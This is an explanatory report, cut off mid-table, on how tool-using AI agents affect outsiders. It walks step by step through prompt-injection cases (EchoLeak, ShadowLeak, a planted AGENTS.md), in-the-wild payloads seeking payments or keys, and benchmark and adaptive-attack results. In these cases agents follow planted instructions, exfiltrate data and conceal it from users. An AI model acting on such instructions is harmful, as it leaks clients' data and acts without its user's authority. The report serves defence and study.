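# Can a general AI model safely be given direct access to documents and tools? How its effects reach people outside the conversation, and how to limit them

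## What changes when a model can read files and use tools?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Until recently, people used these models as chatbots. Someone typed a question, read the answer and decided what to do. Developers have since connected the same general models to mailboxes, file stores, web browsers, databases and payment services. The result is usually called an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop, can call tools and can act on what they return. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that reads a file, searches the web or sends mail.

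An agent with a mailbox can affect people who never talk to it. It can read files that contain their letters and bank details, send them messages, and make requests to their servers. A downstream effect is a consequence for people or institutions that took no part in the conversation.

In this invented example, Ana is a self-employed bookkeeper with 12 clients. She connects an assistant to her mailbox, a folder of her clients' papers, the web, and a tool that sends mail in her name. One client's supplier has written to ask why an invoice is still open, and Ana tells the assistant to reply.

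### How the loop runs

A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, puts Ana's sentence into a longer text, the prompt, and sends that to the model. Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools with descriptions, some facts about the machine, and finally the user's message. Each message in the prompt has a role that marks how much weight the model should give it. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

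The model then produces either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and the values to use. In Ana's case the first call might be a mailbox search for the supplier's name. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. With the supplier's mail now in the prompt, the next call may open the client's folder, and another may fetch the invoice and a bank statement. Eventually the model produces a send-mail call with an address, a subject line and a text, and the harness sends the mail. Ana gets a message only after this, saying that the assistant has answered the supplier.

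The prompt grows with every step because the harness includes the earlier steps each time. It can grow until it reaches the context window, the number of tokens (the numbered fragments into which software cuts text) that the model can handle in one call, input and output together. When a long job nears this limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter stand-in that preserves the gist. So the bank statement the agent opened to look for a payment is still in the context when the model writes the reply to the supplier, as is anything else it opened on the way, including the wrong client's papers. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) identify this mixing of different owners' information in one context as a source of new privacy risks in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, a study of leaks from personal assistants.

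To open a file or send an email, a model emits a request and other code carries it out, according to *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The developers of Spring, a framework for business software, call this separation a critical security consideration because the model never receives direct access to the services behind its tools. Strictly speaking, no model has direct access, and people who use the phrase usually mean that the code executes requests without anyone looking at them first. The separation is still very useful because a program between the request and the action can refuse the request on grounds that do not depend on the model's judgement.

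Some calls, though, run outside any program that Ana's software controls. Anthropic runs its web-search tool on its own servers, where several searches may finish before Ana's application receives any response.

### Connectors, credentials, memory and timers

To let the model read her mailbox, Ana added a connector, a ready-made program that offers tools for one service. Developers used to build a separate connector for each new data source. Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common standard to remove that burden, according to its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. MCP now works with Claude, ChatGPT and many programming tools. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that the company has since donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

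In MCP, the application that Ana uses is called the host, and each connector is called a server. A server can offer data to read, tools to run and templates for common requests. The host connects to each server separately and keeps a boundary between the servers. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, a server may be a program on Ana's own laptop or a remote service. If it is remote, another company may handle the clients' papers. The makers of the agent do not necessarily restrict what a connector does. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, a restricted area in which commands run, covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and that MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. An optional extension of the protocol also lets servers display forms and charts inside the conversation. An action that starts from such a form goes through the same audit and consent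 process as a tool call, according to the Model Context Protocol's release notes (2026).

That path depends on the host. The Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to get the user's explicit consent before they expose user data to a server or invoke a tool, but it also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. Only Ana is a user here, so a host could follow these rules fully without any of her 12 clients hearing of the assistant.

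The connector needs a credential to open the mailbox. This can be a password or a key, but is more often a token that the mail service issues after Ana logs in and agrees. The service then treats the agent's requests as hers. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that these arrangements may involve several systems and organisations, not just a user and an application. The application also has its own credentials, which identify it to the server that grants access. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the application must store these credentials according to which server issued them and must not use them with any other server.

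Such a rule helps keep credentials from ending up in the wrong place, but it doesn't limit what an agent does with a credential that is where it should be. A token for Ana's mailbox may well open the whole mailbox, although the supplier's question concerns only one thread. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, lists this excess permission among the reasons privacy is harder to enforce for an agent than for a chatbot. The opposite practice, least privilege, gives a program only the access its current task needs.

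When an assistant appears to remember Ana's habits from last week, the surrounding software has saved notes and put them into a later prompt. Anthropic offers memory as a tool, a scratchpad that the application stores. Suppose the assistant notes on Monday that a client is behind with its taxes. On Thursday that note may be in the prompt while the model drafts a letter to the client's landlord. Lahjouji and Colaco describe how data from one session can appear in another, even one with a different user. They also found no existing control that meets the duty to delete or revoke what an agent has already written to its memory.

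A timer or an incoming email can start a run without the user prompting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's customers. The groups of calls that scored highest for autonomy include routine health checks on computer systems, monitoring mailboxes for urgent business messages, and sending automatic meeting reminders to participants. If Ana sets her assistant to go through her email at six every morning, a stranger who writes to her at night supplies part of the next prompt. She sees the run's closing message when she gets up.

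### Text that someone reads and text that acts

Granados (2026) writes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that when a model without tools suggests a list of steps, "you become its hands". He fairly complains that this wastes time, but carrying out the steps also gave the user a chance to catch mistakes. If Ana had copied the draft into an email herself, she might well have noticed another client's account number in the second paragraph.

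Lahjouji and Colaco observe that a developer could enforce privacy in a chatbot at one place, by filtering the final answer. This is not enough for an agent, because sensitive data can appear before the final answer in a database query, the rows it returns, the values the model passes to a tool, a note to memory or a message to another agent. Ana's assistant, for example, finishes by reporting that it has answered the supplier. A filter on that report would find nothing wrong, whatever the mail contained.

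How often agents act with nobody watching is hard to establish. In Anthropic's sample, 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. These figures are fairly reassuring about the typical call, but they rest on Claude's own classification of a single company's traffic, and Anthropic could not follow individual calls through to their consequences. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a programmer can often reverse a bad edit. Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which is close to what Ana has asked for.

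There is some evidence that AI agents are shifting towards tools that take action. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorted 177,436 public MCP tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the model. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. However, download counts were available for only about a fifth of the servers, and a download does not show that an agent ever called the tool. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads, so the trend is probably real for programmers, but the data are at most weak evidence of a similar trend among bookkeepers.

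### Three directions of leakage

Here, an interface is any route by which content reaches the model, or by which its output reaches something other than the user's screen. "Interface leakage" is a working term, not a standard one, for information, influence or action that crosses an interface to or from people outside the conversation. Privacy researchers such as Lahjouji and Colaco use "leakage" for information, but the wider sense is useful because the same few connections carry all three.

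*Information out.* An outgoing channel is anything through which the agent can pass information or effects outside. The send-mail tool is an obvious example. Web search is also one, because if the model searches for a client's name together with the word "insolvency", the search company receives both. Stein classes internet search as perception, which is reasonable if the question is what the agent can change, but the search still discloses information about the client. Shim and colleagues cite research in which an agent's clicks, scrolling and navigation revealed facts that the agent never stated.

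The supplier's email is untrusted content, meaning text or images from someone who has no right to instruct the agent. The label applies even if the supplier is honest, because it concerns authority. Every web page that a search returns is also untrusted. Prompt injection means placing instructions in such content so that a model reading it carries them out. In Anthropic's example, one email in an inbox contains an instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outside address.

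An agent's actions can affect people outside the conversation even when no secret is involved. For example, if the agent replies to a supplier and promises payment by Friday, the promise may embarrass or even bind a client who knew nothing about it.

Each direction can involve an attacker or no attacker at all.

| Direction | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Information out | The reply to the supplier quotes a balance from another client's file | Someone who poses as the supplier coaxes the balance out over several mails |
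| Instructions in | A client forwards a note in which one colleague asks another to send the payroll list round, and the assistant sends it | A stranger hides an order to the assistant in a mail to Ana |
| Actions out | The reply promises a payment date that nobody has approved | A hidden order causes the assistant to send false invoices from Ana's address |

A single incident can span all the rows, as when a stranger's instruction leads the assistant to send an email containing a client's papers. Lahjouji and Colaco classify what a leak discloses separately from what triggers it, and in their scheme a planted instruction or excess access can lead to the same disclosure. A client whose balance leaks is no better off if the leak was accidental, but the choice of defence depends heavily on the cause. Software that detects planted instructions won't help when the model, with no attacker involved,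 reveals too much in a polite reply. Whether it reveals too much depends on the setting in which the client gave the information, a view of privacy that scholars call contextual integrity.

### Who is affected

Ana is the agent's owner because she set it up and it works with her authority. She is also its user, the person who talks to it. In a larger firm, the owner and the user would often be different people. Everyone else the agent affects is an outsider.

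The 12 clients are the nearest outsiders. They are data subjects, the people whom the information is about, and they gave Ana their papers so that she could keep their books. The papers also contain information about people she has never met, such as employees on a client's payroll or private customers named on its invoices. The supplier is in a different position because it receives what the assistant writes and may rely on it, for instance by delivering more goods because it was promised payment.

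The assistant can also affect anyone who has Ana's address and writes to her. A stranger who does so might be an attacker, but more often will have an ordinary query. That person may get a wrong answer or someone else's documents, and can't tell whether Ana read the message. The assistant also affects the people who run the websites it visits, since their machines have to handle its requests.

People outside the conversation can't protect themselves in the same way as the user. In Anthropic's own applications, a user can set each action to run freely, wait for approval or stay blocked. Ana could let the assistant read her calendar but require her approval before it sends any email, which would let her stop one she didn't want to send. Her client has no such setting, and is protected only if Ana notices the client's figures in the draft and considers the client's interests.

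## How can a document or message give the model orders?

The model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, which includes both Ana's request and the supplier's email. The markers that give each message its role are also tokens, and the model processes them like the rest, by predicting which token is likely to come next. Developers train models to give more weight to the user's text than to text inside an email. This training produces a tendency, often a strong one, but nothing in the model enforces it. If the supplier's email includes a request for the client's last three bank statements, the model may mention the request to Ana, or it may attach the statements.

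Prompt injection, a term the software developer Simon Willison coined in 2022, exploits this. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its own safety rules. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss the whole subject because they don't much care if a model embarrasses the company that made it. In indirect injection, the kind that matters most for agents, the attacker has no access to the assistant and leaves text in an email, web page or file that the assistant will read later. Greshake and colleagues gave the first systematic account of indirect injection in 2023. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) credit them with showing that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its rules.

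A useful assistant has to follow some of the instructions it finds in emails, which makes training harder than if the model could ignore them all. If the supplier asks Ana to quote the order number in her reply, a useful assistant includes it, even though the supplier has no authority over the assistant. A request to attach the bank statements can be worded the same way. The two requests differ only in what Ana would want, and the model has to infer that from context.

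### Why the repair for databases does not work here

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. Suppose a shop's website has a box for a customer's name, and the program behind it inserts whatever the visitor types there into a query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the query does, and may be able to read or alter the entire database.

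Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries. The program sends the query with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately, as the placeholder's value. The database never treats that value as part of the command, so it searches for a customer whose name is that exact text and finds nobody.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models allow no such repair. The repair works for a database, he says, because a database carries out instructions but only stores or looks up data. Inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can scan for attacks, train the model to prefer real instructions, or mark which parts of the prompt are data, but all of these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He is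 especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He advises developers to assume that someone will fool the model and to limit what it can then do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks a language model may be unsuitable for it.

He claims only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix the problem. His argument is about guarantees, and tests are needed to find out how often attacks succeed. A human clerk has no enforced boundary either, yet most clerks would not send bank statements to a stranger who asked for them in a letter. However, an attacker can rehearse against a private copy of the same assistant as often as necessary before writing to Ana, which is impossible with her clerk.

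### The confused deputy

David C prefers an older comparison, to a "confused deputy". This is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with its notes.

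The customer had no right to change the billing file, and the compiler's work didn't require changing it. Hardy points out that the code for writing the notes was correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. In his phrase, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to keep their authority separate. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer could then give the compiler only files that the customer was allowed to write to.

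Ana's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. The supplier can't open the clients' folder but can write to the assistant, which can open it. If the assistant then sends out a bank statement, its requests to the file store and the mail service both look like valid requests from Ana.

Hardy's solution doesn't transfer easily to language models. It requires the deputy to specify whose authority it is using for each action. A programmer could build that into the compiler by looking at which line of code served which purpose. But a model that has mistaken the supplier's instruction for Ana's would specify Ana's authority. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He does like a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. Taken literally, this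 rule would stop Ana's assistant from looking up the invoice that the supplier is asking about. A later section covers whether a design can keep the protection without losing the usefulness.

### The three ingredients of a theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a practical test for whether an attacker can use an agent to steal data. For the theft to work, the agent must have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Ana's assistant has all three because it can open her clients' papers, read mail from strangers, and send mail.

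Removing any one of them stops the theft. Ana could disconnect the clients' folder and give the assistant a new mailbox that contains only general enquiries. A stranger's order could still reach the model, and the assistant could still send mail, but there would be very little to steal. Or she could keep the folder and let the assistant read only notes she wrote herself, so a stranger's order would never reach it. Or she could block every way for the assistant to send data out, so that it only drafts replies on her screen. A model that followed a stranger's order might still put a client's balance into a draft, but the balance would go no further unless Ana sent it.

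In practice it is hard to remove an ingredient completely. A mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content. So does the clients' folder, which is full of documents from clients and their suppliers. It is also easy to overlook ways for data to get out. Willison counts any web request, including one that only loads an image, and even a link for the user to click. He describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that had all three ingredients in one tool because it could read public comments, open private code and publish changes.

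Between April 2023 and June 2025, Willison recorded this kind of flaw in more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. That is a reasonable fix when the vendor controls those routes, but someone like Ana, who combines connectors from several companies, has no single vendor to do this for her.

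An agent with only two of the ingredients can still do harm. Without private data, it can send false promises to a supplier or, if it has a payment tool, send money to a stranger. Without a way to send data out, it can make a corrupted decision. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications, in which one candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. No data leaves, but the other candidates, who are outsiders, lose a fair hearing and will probably never know. An order could also make Ana's assistant delete a client's papers, or save a note in its memory that a later run, with mail switched on, would read. Even without untrusted content, the assistant can send one client's figures to another by mistake.

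So the trifecta is a good test of the risk to the owner's secrets, but not of the risk to other people. If Ana removes the private data, her clients' papers are safe, but the people who receive mail from her address are no better protected than before. Meta's Rule of Two partly addresses this by treating the ability to change things like the ability to communicate.

### EchoLeak, from incoming mail to outgoing data

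The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. Copilot can read the same mail and files as the employee using it. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral use Aim Security's account to reconstruct the attack's five stages.

1. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking mail. Microsoft had a filter to catch prompt injection, but the mail's instructions read like a request to a human colleague, and the filter let them through.
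2. Later the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material and put the attacker's mail into the prompt along with internal documents.
3. The model followed the planted instructions and wrote sensitive details from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer. A second filter removed outside links, but it didn't recognise the format that this one used.
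4. The employee's program tried to load the image as soon as it displayed the answer. Loading an image means sending a request to its address, and this address now contained the data.
5. The program was supposed to load images only from approved sites. One approved Microsoft service, however, would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The employee only asked a question, and saw at most what looked like a broken image. The mail also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer.

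The program that displayed Copilot's answers provided an outgoing channel. Copilot could not send mail by itself, so a customer who reviewed only its tools might have missed that channel. Stage five is also a confused deputy of Hardy's original kind, since the approved service used its trusted status on behalf of whoever asked. That part had an ordinary software fix. Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and customers did not have to do anything.

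EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration of data theft from Copilot through prompt injection, and Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Researchers had also found a similar leak in Copilot a year earlier. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from a production system. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), the earlier attack began with a phishing email, which caused Copilot to search the inbox and hide the results in a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. The victim had to click the link in that attack, whereas EchoLeak worked without any click. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

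The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that arose when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email again contained hidden instructions, this time to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. Because the request came from the service's servers, it might not appear in the user's browser or an employer's monitoring software. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users. Such fixes block one method of attack at a time. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days, all through the same underlying flaw.

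### What real attackers have done

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak show what skilled researchers can do, not what criminals actually do. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion web pages. Its researchers looked for familiar phrases, used the company's Gemini model to classify the matches, and checked the final set by hand.

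Most of what Google found was fairly harmless. Some website owners left pranks telling assistants to change their tone, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business or to stay away from their site. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and several told assistants to delete the reader's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute number, so the rise may be from a very low base.

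Google concluded that attackers were experimenting and had not yet adopted the researchers' advanced methods at scale. But I expect Google's search method to find mostly crude attempts, because it begins with stock phrases, and the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's filter by avoiding them. The archive also contains no private email, where an attacker would try to reach Ana.

The security company Forcepoint reported ten examples from live websites in the same week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one with complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment and another with a request for secret keys. Forcepoint's researcher considered the payment text ready to use in an attack because it was so specific. The text is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that any agent paid. Neither company found sophisticated,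 coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tooling. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another company, Zscaler, had found hidden text designed to make agents send cryptocurrency.

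Criminals have also begun to sell tools that put hidden instructions into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) describes subscriptions from about $150 a month. An invitation can enter a calendar before its owner accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the week may read it without any action by the user. Proofpoint calls these tools experimental and suspects that most criminals have little reason to switch to them yet, because deceiving people still works so well.

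Reports since August are consistent with this. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, notes that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation, and that an agent that reads a planted instruction doesn't necessarily carry it out. The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February through August 2026 and counted 67% more mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). This count measures discussion, and because it combines three topics, it may be weak evidence about injection in particular.

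A case from October came closer to causing damage. The company Forever Security says it found a planted file called AGENTS.md on a customer's computer, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Coding agents treat a file with that name as standing instructions for the folder they work in. It contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which let their holder use an account without logging in. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage and later reproduced it with both Codex and Claude Code, but it could not establish how the file got there. This is one company's account of one machine, but it describes a live attempt on a real user. It also suggests that teaching models to separate instructions from data won't fully solve the problem, because the agent's software treats this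 file as instructions by design.

There is little evidence of completed harm. In May 2026, Kiri Addison of the security company Darktrace wrote in a Japanese-language article, *メールを介したプロンプトインジェクション攻撃が企業のAIを標的にする仕組みと、それが重要な理由*, that very few cases of harm from prompt injection had been confirmed. I take this as some evidence that such harm was still rare, but not strong evidence, because victims would often fail to notice it. An employee hit by an attack like EchoLeak would have seen a broken image, and an employer might have found no trace of one like ShadowLeak. The people whose details were in the stolen files would have had no logs to check.

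## How often do planted instructions still work?

Researchers estimate how often agents carry out planted instructions by attacking them in simulated offices and banks, because reports of real attacks can't show the rate. Their results range from 0% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from how hard the attacker tries.

### AgentDojo, a simulated office

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test on which much of this research builds. Its four simulated settings are a workplace chat, a travel agency, a bank, and an office with email, a calendar and files. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker's tasks, such as emailing a security code to a stranger. Pairing each user task with each attacker's task from the same setting gives 629 security cases.

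In each case, the software plants the attacker's instruction where an outsider could have written it, such as in an email, and gives the agent the user's task. When the agent finishes, a fixed program checks the simulated mailbox or account to see whether the agent sent the security code. The designers didn't want to use a second language model as the judge, because an instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

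The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. AgentDojo also measures how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack. Without this measure, an agent that refused to do anything would get a perfect score. One defence in the 2024 tests stopped the run whenever a detector flagged a possible injection, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful.

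The standard attack was a crude message telling the agent that another task had to come first. It worked in 45.8% of cases against GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. Addressing the user and the model by their correct names raised this to 47.7%, while getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is because weaker models often accepted the attacker's instructions but failed to carry them out.

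The success rate can also understate harm. In one test, the attacker's goal was to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. The attack scored 0%, although the agent often did one of the two. If the agent sent the email but didn't book the hotel, the test would still count the attack as a failure.

Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a fixed set of attacks would be of limited use, and hoped others would add stronger ones. Researchers still use the simulated settings. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs of tasks, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through them. But recent models easily resist the original attack text. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer test, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks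 in which some third-party instructions are helpful. An agent that ignored everything it read therefore couldn't do well on the test, and would also be useless to Ana.

Some of the developers' own early tests have also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two older injection tests, including one for connectors, because recent models had saturated them, meaning their scores were too close to perfect to tell the models apart. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic's newer benchmark replaced one that its Claude models had nearly saturated.

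### Attackers who adapt

A defence that blocks nearly all known attacks may work only against those attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most originally had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them.

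Their main method of attacking agents was an automated search. A program plants a text, records what the agent does and passes the result to a language model, which writes new versions. The program carries the most promising versions into the next round and stops after at most 800 tries. The team ran this search on 80 AgentDojo cases.

| Model and added defence | User tasks solved | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds |
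|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, user's request repeated after untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 73% | 5% | 96% |

PIGuard, a filter that scans text for planted instructions, resisted attacks better than the other filters, but with it the agent solved only about half as many tasks. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the planted text probably caused them. The search found texts that worked only in the first run, so MELON missed them. Many of the texts that got past filters read like ordinary office rules, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate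 mail.

The attackers in this study had plenty of computing power and, in the tests of filters, could see the filter's confidence score. A stranger writing to Ana would have neither advantage, so the study is a good test of whether a defence is sound but gives a poor estimate of how often real attacks succeed. It also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, which a later section covers, because the attacks would mostly have failed against the way those designs are built.

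Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 human participants. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, the participants together broke every one, while the search broke 69%. This compares many people's combined attempts with a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

Most of the contest entries failed. In one challenge, only 0.2% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded, but the scenario still counted as broken. Developers continue to pay for this kind of persistent testing. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for people who find ways to break leading companies' models.

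### Rates for current models

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Many of the attacks now come from Gray Swan, the company behind that contest. Its benchmark covers coding, tool use, and computer use, in which the agent operates a screen as a person would. The usual measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

The most detailed figures for Anthropic's models are for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes them from the model's card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results on every injection test, so the Opus 5 rates are a reasonable guide to Opus 5.5. Anthropic ran its agent tests on Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

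The figures for Google's Gemini 4 come from Gray Swan's own tests, which it began publishing in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates for three models, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a fourth. A dash in the table means the cited account doesn't give the setting.

| Model | Test | Interface | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
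|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan attacks, Anthropic's card | Coding, tools, computer use | 1 | – | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | Same | 15 | – | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | Browser | – | – | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan attacks, OpenAI's card | Coding, tools, computer use | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Third-party content | 1 | – | 0.21% |
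| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | – | 15 | – | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's tracker | – | 15 | – | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan's tracker | – | – | – | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | – | 15 | – | 94.3% |

The rates for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in this table come from different sets of attacks, 1,130 in Anthropic's card and 1,810 in OpenAI's, so they don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant. Both companies also tested an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with 15 attempts, and its rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Comparisons within a card are safer. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's card, and Astra's was a little under a third of Sol's in OpenAI's.

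Even the ranking of the models can change between tests. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded slightly more often against Sol (3.77%) than against the less capable Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, Sol was the most resistant of the GPT-5.6 models.

Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2% come from very different attacks, though the figures are almost identical. OpenAI's figure for Astra comes from GPT-Red, a model it built to attack other models and presented in *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI also used this approach to train Astra, so the result partly measures resistance to the kind of attack Astra was trained on. The 8.5% from Gray Swan's attacks is probably better evidence of how Astra would fare against an unfamiliar attacker.

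Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, with reasoning mode on, 31.5% of single attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. A business that builds its own agent on a model may not get the safeguards that the model's developer uses in its own product.

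How often planted instructions work also depends on the interface. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding setting, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a screen. Ana would therefore learn little from the coding result about the risk to her mailbox.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a useful check on developers who otherwise test their own models. The company says it runs each new release through its tests and doesn't publish the test items, so that they stay out of training data. Gray Swan is only partly independent, since it also supplies attacks for the tests in developers' own model cards and built 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it funds the public tests itself and controls the findings. An Nvidia model, Nemotron, has the worst prompt-injection score, which is somewhat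 reassuring.

PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, built on long office tasks, is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% success rate contradicts that, unless the claim predates it. Either way, two separate groups report successful attacks on one of the most resistant models.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the next. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

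1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has only a 0.5% chance of working and an attacker makes 200 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but published results show that they aren't. The next table applies the formula to single-attempt rates from the Claude cards. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

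| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
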